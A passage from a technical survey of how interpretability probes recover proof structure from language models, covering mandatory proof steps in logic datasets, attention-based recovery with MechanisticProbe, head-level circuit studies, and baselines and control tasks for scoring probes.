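Juran and colleagues use a removal test to find the mandatory steps. They take one proof, forbid one of its steps, and derive everything that still follows from the theory. If the query no longer follows, the step is mandatory. They repeat this for each step in the proof. They can start from any proof, because every proof contains all the mandatory steps.

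Suppose the Erin theory also contained "Erin is kind" and "Kind people are rough", and the only inference rule were modus ponens. The query could still be proved without the step from "cold" to "rough", because Erin would be rough through being kind, but it could not be proved without the step from "rough" to "white". Only the second of the gold proof's two steps would therefore be mandatory. The problem would have two minimal premise sets, and the only statement in both would be "If someone is rough then they are white."

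Whether the test finds a step mandatory or avoidable depends on the inference rules. Adding a rule leaves every earlier proof valid and may allow new ones. A step that the test finds avoidable is therefore also avoidable for any reasoner with additional rules, but such a reasoner may be able to avoid a step that the test finds mandatory.

Juran and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of five rules. The premises are *a*, *a* → *b*, *b* → *c*, *c* → *d*, *d* → *e* and *e* → *f*, and the goal is *f*. With modus ponens alone there is one proof, and all five of its steps are mandatory. They then add hypothetical syllogism, which derives A → C from A → B and B → C and is the inference that merges the two rules about Erin. The goal now has 42 minimal proofs, meaning proofs with no superfluous step. Each still takes five steps and uses all six premises, but no step occurs in all 42.

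The proofs differ only in how they group neighbouring premises. For a chain of *d* rules, the number of groupings is a Catalan number:

number of proofs = (2*d*)! / (*d*! × (*d* + 1)!)

This gives 1, 2, 5, 14 and 42 proofs for chains of one to five rules. The two proofs for a two-rule chain correspond to the two Erin proofs. A one-rule chain has only one proof, which is why the cutoff that Hou and colleagues chose removes the ambiguity. PrOntoQA's five-hop problem about Alex has the same form as the five-rule chain, so it has one proof for a reasoner that applies one rule at a time but 42 for one that can merge rules.

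### How much of each dataset's proof is mandatory

Juran and colleagues applied these measures to several datasets, after checking that their translations into logic reproduced the answers. The datasets included ProofWriter and FLD×2, a 2024 dataset of generated problems that uses a wider range of inference rules than ProofWriter. The table gives averages per problem.

| Dataset | Problems | Steps in smallest proof | Mandatory steps | Problems with no mandatory step |
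|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, depth 5 | 300 | 5.05 | 4.74 | 0.7% |
| ProofWriter, all depths | 1,800 | 2.52 | 2.35 | 19% |
| FLD×2, depth 5 | 400 | 3.08 | 2.08 | 18% |
| FLD×2, all depths | 400 | 1.65 | 0.98 | 40% |

At depth 5, ProofWriter problems require almost all of their steps. The 19 percent across all depths consists mostly of depth-0 questions, which have no steps. This is compatible with the many alternative proofs in RuleTaker, whose design ProofWriter shares, because alternative proofs often overlap. Saha and colleagues found that about 75 percent of questions with four proofs have at least one statement and one edge common to all four. The weaknesses Juran and colleagues found in ProofWriter are its unused facts and repeated rule combinations.

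In FLD×2, by contrast, a depth-5 problem has on average only 2.08 steps that every proof must take. Part of the gap arises because FLD×2 counts going from "everyone" to a particular individual as a step. Without those steps, the stated depth averages 4.35, still more than twice the number of mandatory steps. Adding contraposition, which FLD×2's own proofs use, to the audit's inference rules lowers the average number of mandatory steps to 1.37. These averages leave out the 35 percent of depth-5 problems that the audit's rules could not derive, including those that rely on temporary assumptions.

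The premises in FLD×2's gold proofs are much more reliable than the steps. In every problem that Juran and colleagues examined, the gold premises were the only minimal premise set. The gold proof is therefore a good reference for which premises a model needs, but a poor one for how the model combines them.

A logic solver can find minimal premise sets without a list of inference rules, so Juran and colleagues could also check FOLIO, whose logic is too varied for their analysis of steps. In 112 problems from the corrected version with the answer "true" or "false", an answer needs 4.1 of the 6.6 premises on average, and 93 percent of the problems have only one minimal premise set. Three stories in the validation set have formalized premises that contradict each other, though in one story this is true only if different names must refer to different individuals. Anything follows from a contradiction,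 so a probe study should leave these stories out.

ProverQA, a 2025 dataset that uses a theorem prover to verify its problems, records a chain of reasoning for each one. The premises in the chain are always sufficient, but a subset of them would also suffice in 8 percent of easy problems, 30 percent of medium ones and 54 percent of hard ones. If a model used only that subset and a probe detected this correctly, scoring the probe against the recorded chain would count the unneeded premises as misses.

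Some problems can be proved from more than one minimal set of premises. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 900 problems, each with between two and 19 such sets. In one example, Emma can enter a vault with a PIN, a fingerprint or a security escort, and no premise is common to all three proofs. Juran and colleagues found that none of the *LogicGraph* problems with eight or more proofs has a premise that appears in every proof.

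### Why ProofWriter's steps are both mandatory and avoidable

The Erin example comes from ProofWriter and has a proof that avoids both recorded steps. This does not contradict the result for ProofWriter, because the two findings depend on different inference rules. Juran and colleagues represented each ProofWriter rule as a set of statements about individuals, such as "if Erin is cold then Erin is rough", and let a step apply such a statement only to facts already established. ProofWriter's recorded proofs follow the same restriction, under which no step can derive "Cold people are white".

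If rules can be merged, the three Erin statements have two proofs and no mandatory step. Juran and colleagues acknowledge this in their limitations with an abstract example of the same form. The figure of 4.74 mandatory steps is therefore correct for a reasoner that applies rules one at a time, but an upper bound for one that can also merge them.

How far the number drops depends on the shape of the proof. In the ProofWriter problem about Fiona from Zhong and colleagues, the proof that she is nice starts from the fact that she is cold and has five steps:

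- Fiona is cold, so she is green.
- She is green, so she is young.
- She is green and young, so she is smart.
- She is smart, so she is red.
- She is green and red, so she is nice.

All five steps are mandatory if the reasoner applies the rules one at a time. A reasoner that can merge only rules with one condition can form "Cold people are young" and skip the second step, but it still needs the other four. A reasoner that can merge any of the rules could work out that all cold people are nice and apply that to Fiona only at the end, so none of the five steps would be mandatory.

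Juran and colleagues also tested inference rules that combine two steps into one. These rules lowered the average number of mandatory steps from 11.1 to 8.7 but largely preserved the ranking of problems, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Comparisons between problems are therefore more robust than the counts. The premises are even more robust, because both Erin proofs need all three statements.

Nobody has established which of these inference rules a language model follows internally, so a study that scores the order of steps should name the rules it assumes. A low score may mean that the model did not reason, or that it reasoned in larger steps than those in the recorded proof.

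### Scoring against more than one proof

The simplest remedy is to keep only problems with a single recorded proof, as Hou and colleagues did. Ordinary precision and recall then work without changes. But these problems may have other proofs, since a dataset's list normally leaves out proofs that merge rules. Excluding problems with such unlisted proofs means discarding most of the deep problems.

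Another remedy is to accept any valid proof. With ProofWriter's stored proofs, a researcher can compare the reconstruction *R* with each gold proof *G*₁, *G*₂, … and keep the best match:

score = the highest F1(*R*, *G*ᵢ)

Saha and colleagues evaluated written proofs by precision, the share of predicted proofs that exactly match a gold proof, and recall, the share of gold proofs that the system found. This recall is unsuitable for most probes, because a model that used one gold proof should not be penalized for not using the others. Saha and colleagues calculated that a perfect system giving one proof per question would reach only 92 percent recall on RuleTaker's depth-5 collection.

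Taking the best match also makes it easier to score well by luck. A random ordering of the three Erin statements agrees with the gold proof one time in six. If the merged ordering also counts as correct, the chance rises to one in three. More recorded proofs can raise it further, so any baseline must also be scored on its best match, using the same gold proofs as the probe.

Training is also more complicated when a problem has several gold proofs. When Saha and colleagues trained an existing single-proof system with each gold proof as a separate example, its F1 fell slightly, from 84.7 to 83.7. Their own best system reached 88.7. During training, it pairs predicted proofs with gold proofs in whichever way gives the smallest total error. A probe with one output could similarly learn from the gold proof closest to its prediction.

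A theorem prover can check whether a proof is valid without comparing it to a reference proof. Wu and colleagues had a language model translate each step of a written proof into logic. A prover then checked that each step followed from the premises it cited, and that the conclusion followed from all the premises used. The method agreed with human graders on 98.8 percent of steps and 95.2 percent of proofs. Language models that judged the proofs using a reference proof agreed on at most 87.2 percent of steps and 83.9 percent of proofs. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (Chen, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses a similar check to train a model on ProverQA. A correct answer receives a reward of 1 if the prover verifies every step, and 0.3 otherwise.

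These checks suit written reasoning, where each step states its conclusion. A probe usually gives only marked statements, heights or edges, which a researcher would have to convert into steps. A prover would also accept a proof that jumps from all the premises straight to the answer. Chen and colleagues require each step to depend on fewer than five earlier statements, but the Erin proof has only three premises, so a single jump could still pass. A check for short problems should therefore restrict each step to a named inference rule.

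Even a valid proof may not reflect how the model reasons. Tafjord and colleagues trained a system on closed-world proofs up to depth 3 and tested it at depth 5. It wrote a correct proof for 27.4 percent of the test questions. When they asked it about each step separately, its answers confirmed the correct proof for only 13.8 percent of the test questions.

The remaining remedy is to score only what every proof needs. Let *M* be the statements that occur in every minimal premise set, *U* those that occur in at least one, and *P* those that the probe marks as used. Then:

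recall = |*P* ∩ *M*| / |*M*|

precision = |*P* ∩ *U*| / |*P*|

Statements that only some proofs use no longer affect recall, and marking them doesn't lower precision. The same method works for edges if mandatory steps replace mandatory premises. The table compares the remedies on the enlarged Erin problem, where Erin can be proved rough either from being cold or from being kind, and the recorded proof uses "cold".

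| Statements the probe marks | F1, recorded proof | F1, best match | F1, mandatory premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erin is cold; cold → rough; rough → white | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Erin is kind; kind → rough; rough → white | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Erin is cold; kind → rough; rough → white | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Erin is cold; cold → rough | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

In the second row, scoring against a single answer key gives a correct reconstruction much too low a score. In the third row, the probe mixes parts of two proofs, and the result proves nothing. Only the mandatory-premise score doesn't reflect this error. In the last row, the probe misses the one rule that every proof needs, but the other two scores drop only slightly. Mandatory-premise scoring also fails when *M* is empty, as in the larger LogicGraph problems.

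Juran and colleagues use a related test for written proofs, checking whether the cited premises are enough to establish the answer. After training on problems whose steps were all mandatory, Qwen3-0.6B passed on 63 percent of new problems of the same kind. Random sets of premises of the same size would have passed on 29 percent. They note that the test checks only the choice of premises, not the individual inferences.

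For open-world ProofWriter, the score for mandatory premises is the best main score because it is valid whether or not the model merges rules. Researchers can also report the best match over all recorded proofs to catch mixtures. They should score order or edges only for mandatory steps and state the inference rules behind them. Single-proof problems are still useful for developing a probe, and chains like Erin's can be used to study merging. A researcher can look in the hidden states for both "Erin is rough" and "Cold people are white", then remove each in turn to see which one affects the answer.

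## Reading a proof tree from attention weights

In 2023, Hou and colleagues introduced MechanisticProbe, an early attempt to recover a proof tree from a language model's attention weights. Later studies of attention on logic problems mostly examine individual heads instead of averaging over all of them. None of the later studies described below produces a tree that a researcher can score against a gold proof, so MechanisticProbe is still a good example of the whole procedure, from raw weights to recovery score.

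### Condensing the weights

The aim is to predict the proof tree *G* from the attention weights *A*, which contain one number for each layer, each head and each pair of tokens. Take a one-step version of the Erin problem. The query is "Erin is rough", and the proof uses two of the theory's 17 statements, "Erin is cold" and "If someone is cold then they are rough". Suppose the prompt has 150 tokens, five of them in the query. LLaMA 7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, and four simplifications shrink its weights as follows:

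| Stage | Numbers left |
|---|---|
| All attention weights | 23,040,000 |
| Keep only the weights that link the query's tokens to the prompt | 768,000 |
| Average the 32 heads in each layer | 24,000 |
| Pool the tokens of each statement into one value | 576 |
| Drop 13 layers | 342 |

The first simplification differs between the two models that Hou and colleagues studied. For GPT-2, they keep only the last token's attention, because the model predicts the answer from that token. For LLaMA, they keep the attention of every token in the query.

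They read these weights directly and do not trace attention back through the layers to the original words. Tracing fails in deep models that read from left to right, because every position can draw on the first token, and its share of the traced information grows with each layer. If the first token receives at least a share ε of the attention at every position, then after *L* layers:

first token's share ≥ 1 − (1 − ε)^*L*

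With ε = 0.1 and 32 layers, the first token would account for at least 97 percent of the total, whatever the problem was about.

The text and the equation differ on the third simplification. Hou and colleagues write that they take the mean over a statement's tokens and then the maximum over the query's tokens, and their diagram shows the same. Their equation takes the maximum both times. Suppose the query word "rough" puts weights of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.10 on the three words of "Erin is cold", and puts 0.10 on one word of the eight-word rule and 0.01 on each of the others. The means are 0.04 for the fact and about 0.02 for the rule, but both maximums are 0.10. Hou and colleagues say they prefer the mean because the maximum cannot separate statements that share many words. However, the mean lowers the values of long statements, and rules are usually longer than facts. Anyone who repeats the study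 should check the released code and report which version they used.

To choose which layers to drop, they switched off attention one layer at a time, starting from the top, and left it off where accuracy fell only slightly. On ProofWriter, this removed the top 13 layers of LLaMA when the prompt contained four solved examples, and 18 layers of a LLaMA fine-tuned on the task. Accuracy fell by about 2 points in both cases.

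### Two classifiers and one score

Hou and colleagues then split the prediction of the tree into two parts:

*P*(*G* | *A*) = *P*(*V* | *A*) · *P*(*G* | *V*, *A*)

*V* is the set of statements in the tree. The first factor covers selection, meaning which statements the proof uses. The second covers how the used statements are arranged, which only requires predicting their heights because these trees never have more than one node at any height above 0. A nearest-neighbour classifier predicts each part.

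The height classifier receives the correct set *V* from the gold proof. In the Erin problem, it only has to assign heights 0 and 1 to two statements, because *V* excludes the 15 distractors. The height score can therefore be high even when the selection score is so low that the two classifiers together would rarely produce the right tree.

Both classifiers get a macro-averaged F1. Hou and colleagues compare it with the F1 that the same classifier reaches on the attention weights of an untrained model, one with the same architecture but random parameters:

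score = (F1 of the model − F1 of the random model) / (1 − F1 of the random model)

A score of 0 means that the trained model's attention is no more informative than the random model's, and 1 means perfect recovery. (The scores below are multiplied by 100.) For LLaMA with four solved examples, on one-step problems with four statements, the height classifier had an F1 of 96.50, against 47.39 for the random model:

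(96.50 − 47.39) / (100 − 47.39) = 93.3 percent

On problems with 24 statements, the selection classifier had an F1 of 53.25, against 48.40:

(53.25 − 48.40) / (100 − 48.40) = 9.4 percent

The normalised score shows that an F1 of 53 is barely above the random model's. This normalised score can be negative, although Hou and colleagues give its range as 0 to 1. In one of their GPT-2 experiments, the height F1 was 51.11, slightly below the random model's 51.75, and they list the result as "< 1".

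### GPT-2 on lists of numbers

The first experiment used a task simpler than deduction, in which GPT-2 had to output the *k*-th smallest of 16 numbers. Each number corresponds to a statement in a deduction task. The tree contains the *k* smallest numbers, with the *k*-th smallest as its root, so selection means finding the *k* smallest and height prediction means identifying which of them is the answer. Hou and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 for each *k* from 1 to 8. Without fine-tuning, GPT-2 never gave the right answer.

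| *k* | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Selection, original | Selection, fine-tuned | Height, original | Height, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.4 | 5.9 | 93.7 | 20.7 | 98.1 |
| 4 | 94.9 | 20.7 | 88.3 | 8.0 | 92.5 |
| 6 | 92.6 | 24.8 | 86.9 | 11.2 | 95.1 |
| 8 | 91.3 | 22.3 | 78.7 | 1.1 | 93.9 |

The large gap between the two versions is good evidence that the probe responds to something the model acquires when it learns the task. The original GPT-2's selection scores exceed 20 at *k* = 4, 6 and 8 even though the model cannot do the task at all, so a score in that range does not imply successful computation.

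When Hou and colleagues lengthened the list to 64 numbers, accuracy fell from almost 100 percent to about 15 percent as *k* rose to 32. The height score dropped to zero at around *k* = 20, while the selection score stayed above 30. The researchers infer that the model works in two stages and that the second stage fails before the first.

### LLaMA on rules and science questions

For ProofWriter, Hou and colleagues probed the model on 1,024 sampled test problems, which it had to answer directly with "true" or "false". On depth-0 questions, LLaMA scored 50 percent with no solved examples in the prompt, 76 with two, 82 with four and 54 with eight, so they used four. A version they fine-tuned by changing only its attention parameters answered every question correctly.

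Their second language task was the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of multiple-choice science questions for middle-school students. They used about 1,000 questions whose reasoning trees other researchers had annotated. The ranges in the table cover one-step ProofWriter problems with 4 to 24 statements, and the low selection scores come from the problems with more statements.

| Task | Version of LLaMA | Accuracy | Selection | Height |
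|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, depth 0 | Four examples | 81.7 | 57.2 | – |
| ProofWriter, depth 0 | Fine-tuned | 100 | 49.1 | – |
| ProofWriter, depth 1 | Four examples | 86.1–95.1 | 9.4–44.8 | 77.6–93.3 |
| ProofWriter, depth 1 | Fine-tuned | 100 | 15.8–48.1 | 89.3–96.4 |
| ARC, depth 1 | Four examples | 56.3 | 97.5 | 61.7 |
| ARC, depth 2 | Four examples | 55.4 | 96.5 | 53.4 |

Hou and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes LLaMA follow the reasoning tree more clearly, and that the fine-tuned model always has higher probing scores. This is true at depth 1, but at depth 0 the fine-tuned model has a lower selection score, 49.1 against 57.2, although it makes no mistakes.

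The ARC results show even more clearly that a model's attention can distinguish useful statements from useless ones without reliably leading to the right answer. The probe found the useful statements almost perfectly, yet LLaMA answered only 56 percent of the questions correctly.

The height scores on ProofWriter look much stronger, but Hou and colleagues kept only problems with at most one rule application, so a high score may only mean that the probe separates facts from rules. The depth-2 ARC questions are the study's only language problems with longer trees, and their height score is the lowest in the table.

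### Layers, accuracy and robustness

To find where in the model the structure appears, Hou and colleagues repeated the probing with only the first layer's attention, then the first two layers', and so on. In fine-tuned GPT-2, selection scores were high within the first few layers, but height scores did not become high until layer 10 of 12. In LLaMA with four examples, selection scores levelled off by layer 2 on both ProofWriter and ARC, while height scores kept rising until the middle layers. On ProofWriter, the probe could identify the facts used in a proof by layer 2, but it needed more layers to identify the rules.

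Hou and colleagues interpret this as the model first finding the useful statements and then reasoning with them. The curves support a weaker claim, because they only show when a probe can detect the information. A model has little opportunity to work out what follows from what in two layers, so selection that peaks there could depend on something as simple as shared words.

They also tested whether the probing scores correlate with accuracy. They computed LLaMA's accuracy and both scores on 2,048 random samples of 64 to 128 ProofWriter problems. Accuracy correlated at 0.27 with the selection score and 0.71 with the height score, and the two scores were uncorrelated with each other. They also negated one statement that the proof didn't use in each problem, which leaves the correct answer unchanged. Accuracy fell by around 10 percent where the height score was below 0.7 and rose by around 4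 percent where it was high.

The 0.71 is the best evidence in the study that LLaMA's recovered structure has some connection to its answers. But it comes from comparing samples of problems, and a sample with more easy problems could score higher on both measures. It also does not show that changing the attention would change the answer.

Hou and colleagues ran a pruning experiment, but only on GPT-2's number task. They measured how narrowly each head's attention concentrates on numbers of a particular rank, such as the second smallest, and, separately, on particular positions in the list. Removing the 10 percent of heads most specialized by rank caused a large drop in accuracy, while removing the 40 percent most specialized by position made little difference.

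So the rank-specialized heads matter for finding the *k*-th smallest number. It is less clear that the model follows the tree, because any method of solving the task would need to compare the numbers by size, and removing the heads that do this would hurt any such method. There is no comparable experiment for LLaMA, so the claim that it uses the decoded tree on ProofWriter rests on the correlations.

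### Tracing heads back from the answer

Hou and colleagues list averaging across attention heads as one of their limitations, since heads can have different functions. In a ProofWriter example from *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026), some heads in Qwen3-8B attend almost entirely to the current token, while others link a copied phrase to its original. Averaging therefore mixes heads that carry no information about the proof with heads that might.

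Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, analyzed the attention heads of Llama-2 7B separately as it wrote solutions to PrOntoQA problems with invented categories. They first looked for heads whose output, when converted directly into a word, gave the correct next word of the solution. For each one, they traced the positions it attended to, worked out what information those positions held, and found the earlier heads that had put it there. They repeated this until they reached the first layer or the first token.

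The nodes of the resulting tree are attention heads rather than statements, so there is no gold proof to compare it with. The tree shows where the model gets each word. Several heads, all in layer 16 or later of the model's 32, supplied the same answer in parallel. Some took it from the problem, others from steps the model had already written, and others from the solved examples in the prompt, where the same invented word had a different role. A single proof tree would hide this redundancy. A head that copies a conclusion from an earlier written step shows only that the model can reread its own solution.

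Dutta and colleagues came closer to recovering the edges of a proof with a separate probe on hidden states. The task was to classify two categories as related (as in "numpuses are rompuses"), related by a negative statement, or unrelated. A linear probe failed, but a four-layer neural network succeeded, with its best results between layers 10 and 15 of the language model. However, a probe of that size may be computing part of the relation itself.

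### From the query to the rule to the fact

Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, examined attention before the model had written anything. Their problems have two rules and three facts, for example:

- First rule: If either A or B is true, then C is true.
- Second rule: If D is true, then E is true.
- Facts: A and D are true, but B is false.
- Query: Is C true or false?

After a few solved examples, the model writes a short proof that begins with the relevant fact, "A is true". To produce that first "A", it has to find the right rule and then the right fact. In Gemma-2-9B, Hong and colleagues found four kinds of heads with different attention patterns. The table lists one head of each kind and the average share of its attention that goes to the target. For the last three, the shares exclude attention to the solved examples.

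| Layer | Main target of the head's attention | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | The conclusion of the queried rule | Over 85% |
| 23 | The variable in the query | About 50% |
| 26 | The sentence with the relevant fact | About 60% |
| 30 | The variable that begins the answer | About 80% |

The layer-19 head attends to the rule from the position of the query variable, and the layer-26 head attends to the fact from the last token of the prompt. A probe that used only the last token's attention, as MechanisticProbe does for GPT-2, would miss the rule lookup. Here the rule lookup comes before the fact lookup, whereas in the layer-wise result for LLaMA, used facts became identifiable before used rules. The two results don't contradict each other, since the models and problems differ, but they are a reason not to assume that a model processes statements in the order of their height in the gold proof.

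Hong and colleagues backed up the attention patterns with interventions. They ran Gemma on the original prompt but fixed all but 13 of its heads at the values they take when the query asks about E instead of C. The 13 heads left to respond normally came from all four kinds, and with them the model's preference for the correct first word over the alternative recovered to 94 percent of its usual strength. When they also fixed the heads that find the rule, the preference reversed to −97 percent, about the same as when all the heads were fixed. When they instead fixed the heads that process facts, it was 17 percent.

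This is much stronger evidence of use than a probing score, and the task includes distractors. But Hong and colleagues tested only problems that need one rule, not longer chains. Gemma-2-9B's errors also limit the result, since it wrote a correct proof about 83 percent of the time. The same four kinds of heads also appeared in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-27B, though in the larger Gemma model some fact-processing heads influenced the answer directly. Three-layer transformers that the researchers trained on the task were almost always right, but their components had less clearly separate roles.

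### Heads that choose the next step

*Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) extended the approach to multi-step proofs by having the model write each step as a line in a fixed notation that names the premises, the rule and the new conclusion. Most tokens in each line are easy to predict. The uncertain ones, to which the model often gives a probability below 0.8, are mainly those where it chooses a premise, stops adding premises, or chooses a rule.

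For each kind of choice, Nguyen and colleagues built pairs of prompts that differ only in what should determine it. In one pair, "If L then N" is Rule 3 in the original prompt and Rule 2 in the altered one, so the correct rule number changes. They then ran the model on the altered prompt, restored one head to its original activity, and measured the change in the probability of the original choice:

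effect = *p*(original choice | altered prompt, head restored) − *p*(original choice | altered prompt)

The strongest head for choosing a rule in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average effect of more than 30 percent over many pairs. In the Qwen models, the strongest had an effect of more than 12 percent. Heads that pick up information from the facts and rules tended to be in earlier layers than heads that make the choices.

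Nguyen and colleagues then switched off the heads most important for all three kinds of choice, about 3 percent of the total. The table gives the percentage of correct steps on their synthetic problems, the percentage of correct final answers on ProofWriter and PrOntoQA, and how often the output still followed the notation.

| Model | Synthetic, steps | ProofWriter, answers | PrOntoQA, answers | Valid notation, ProofWriter / PrOntoQA |
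|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.1 | 33.3 | 0.0 | 94.2 / 100 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0 | 33.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 / 2.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.3 | 34.2 | 0.4 | 44.0 / 15.8 |
| Phi-4 | 0.0 | 41.0 | 35.0 | 99.7 / 99.8 |

Before the intervention, Qwen3-8B got about 65 percent of the synthetic steps right and Llama about 50 percent. Guessing would give 33 percent on ProofWriter and 50 percent on PrOntoQA. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads lowered accuracy far less than the intervention did.

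Phi-4 gives the clearest result because it continued to write well-formed lines, but with the wrong content. In one PrOntoQA problem, given that Rex was a jompus, it applied the rule "Each numpus is fruity" and concluded that Rex was a numpus. The Qwen models' notation often broke down, so their low scores may reflect a more general failure to write the solution. Llama scored zero on PrOntoQA because it repeated itself until it ran out of space and never gave an answer. Removing all three groups of heads also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by more than removing random heads did, so the heads are not exclusive to deduction.

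The heads were fairly stable when Nguyen and colleagues replaced the notation with ordinary sentences. At least three of the top five heads stayed the same for all ten of the roles the researchers had defined in Llama, and for seven of the ten in Qwen3-8B. But the sentences kept the same sequence of steps as the notation. Since the model writes out the proof, the study explains how it chooses the next line, but doesn't show whether the same heads carry out a proof when the model answers in one word.

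### Combining the two approaches

Looking at attention maps without any intervention is much less informative. *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025) compares two models on one proof from PrOntoQA-OOD. In Gemma-2-9B, 13 heads gave the correct next word, "transparent", more attention than anything except the first token, while several GPT-2 heads attended more to a wrong word. This pattern shows which word the model is about to write, but not which statements support it.

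*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) presents a more systematic alternative, an algorithm that analyzes one input at a time. It collects the attention operations it can explain as copying between particular tokens, then discards those that do not help the model's prediction. The links come from the model's own computation, so no classifier has to learn them from gold proofs.

A new version of MechanisticProbe could use interventions to find the attention heads that affect the model's answer, then give only those heads' attention to the two classifiers. The model would need to answer directly, as in the original study, and the proofs would need several mandatory steps, which the original study lacked. For deeper proofs, Zhong and colleagues instead trained their probes on hidden states and compared them with three baselines.

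## Baselines, and the test for shared words

A probe's score can reflect the model's reasoning, but also the probe's own capacity to learn, the wording of single sentences, or words that several sentences share. Zhong and colleagues appended one statement from the proof to the theory and averaged the hidden states over that statement's tokens. They then used linear probes to predict the statement's depth, its distance from other statements, and whether an edge joins two of them. To separate the possible sources of the score, they ran three baselines, which repeated this procedure with shuffled labels, without the theory, and with word features in place of hidden states. Hou and colleagues used a fourth baseline, a model with random parameters. None of the four tests whether a probe merely detects which words a statement shares with the query or the theory, and in a short proof this overlap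 can be enough to find the whole proof tree.

### What the common baselines rule out

A randomly initialised model is given the same prompt as the trained one but has learned nothing, so its score shows how much a probe can get from the prompt's wording and layout alone. This can be a lot, because a random network still passes on much of its input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a simple probe on a random BERT predicted the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences better than chance. In the study by Hou and colleagues, a random LLaMA reached a selection F1 of 62 on one-step problems with four statements, where coin flips would average about 50 if two of the four are used.

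Hou and colleagues correct for this by measuring how far the trained model exceeds the random one. However, this correction leaves in the effects of everything the model learned in training, including skills much simpler than deduction. For example, some heads in trained models link a repeated phrase to its earlier occurrence. A random network has not learned to do this, so comparing against it does not remove the effect of word matching.

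*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests other comparison models, such as one with a single block reset or a checkpoint from partway through training. For proofs, the most useful comparison would be a model that can match words but cannot apply rules. A close example is the copy of RoBERTa that Clark and colleagues trained only on queries that repeat a stated fact.

Shuffled labels break the connection between each problem and its gold proof. A probe trained on them should score at chance on new problems, and a higher score points to a leak between training and test data or a measure that gives high scores even to guesses. Performance nearly collapsed when Zhong and colleagues shuffled their labels, which they take as evidence that the probe's capacity does not explain its success. The test is weaker than that, because a probe that had only memorized that "Erin is cold" is usually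 a starting fact would also do well with the real labels and fail with shuffled ones, just as a probe that detects deduction would.

Removing the theory tests how much a probe can learn from the wording of a single statement. If the model is given only "Erin is rough", it has no rules to apply, so a probe can succeed only through regularities such as some attributes appearing as conclusions more often than others. Zhong and colleagues found a signal of this kind on ProofWriter that was about equally weak in every layer. It was slightly stronger on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where they think the wording reveals more. But removing the theory rules out every comparison between the statement and the theory, simple or complex, so the gap between this baseline and the full method shows that the theory matters but not what the model does with it.

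Bag-of-words features record which words a text contains and ignore their order. On ProofWriter, this baseline did even worse than the one that uses the statement without its theory. This result rules out explanations based on word frequency. The baseline also addresses a small part of the overlap problem, because the probes for pairs of statements use the absolute difference between two feature vectors. With word counts as features, that difference shows which words the two statements do not share, but not which words either one shares with the theory.

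The choice of test problems matters as much as the choice of baseline. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes that predict which capabilities a request needs, and compares them with classifiers given only the text. The table shows, for Llama 3.1 8B, the percentage of requests for which all three predicted properties were correct.

| | Hidden-state probe | Bag of words | Short word sequences | Sentence embeddings |
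|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 94.0 | 83.3 | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| 220 requests with misleading wording | 60.5 | 38.6 | 35.9 | 37.3 |

The probe's lead over bag of words doubled from 11 to 22 points, so it was detecting more than individual words. But the probe's own score fell 34 points, which suggests that wording had helped it on the ordinary requests. Proof studies need a comparable set of problems in which shared words point to the wrong statements.

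Position needs its own baseline, especially for PrOntoQA, where sentence order can reveal the proof. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) includes such a baseline in its study of reasoning operations in written solutions. Position and wording each predicted the operation to some extent, and hidden states predicted it better than either.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Label shuffling can't expose a probe that memorizes words, because each occurrence of a word gets a fresh random label and there is nothing to memorize. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, solved this by giving each distinct word one random label that it keeps in every sentence. If the real task is to label parts of speech, "dog" might always be a verb in the control task and "run" always an adjective. These labels say nothing about grammar, but a probe can still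 predict them in new sentences by recognizing the word and remembering its label. The better it does, the less its success on the real task reveals about the language model. Hewitt and Liang therefore subtract one accuracy from the other:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tried several probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe for parts of speech | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
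|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three are equally good at the real task. But the large network can learn almost any labelling of words, so its 97.3 percent is poor evidence that ELMo itself represents parts of speech. Shrinking the network reduced this problem, but dropout, a common way to restrain a probe by randomly switching off some of its inputs during training, did not reliably do so.

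Hou and colleagues call their random model a control task and cite Hewitt and Liang, but Hewitt and Liang treat the two as different, complementary tests. The random model tests what training added to the representation, while the control task tests what the probe can learn on its own. Hewitt and Liang's results show why both are useful. A linear probe reached 96.3 percent accuracy on an untrained network and 96.6 percent on ELMo's second layer, which alone would suggest that training added almost nothing. But selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo. They attribute this difference to the probe relying more on recognizing individual words in the untrained network.

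Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a standard check in 2026. A version for proofs could assign each distinct statement a random height and use that same height in every problem where the statement appears. This would be a demanding test on ProofWriter, because its small vocabulary makes sentences such as "Erin is cold" easy to memorize.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to reasoning. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning will recover the answer. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control gives every position a fixed random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the advantage of early positions but removes any other link between states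 and labels.

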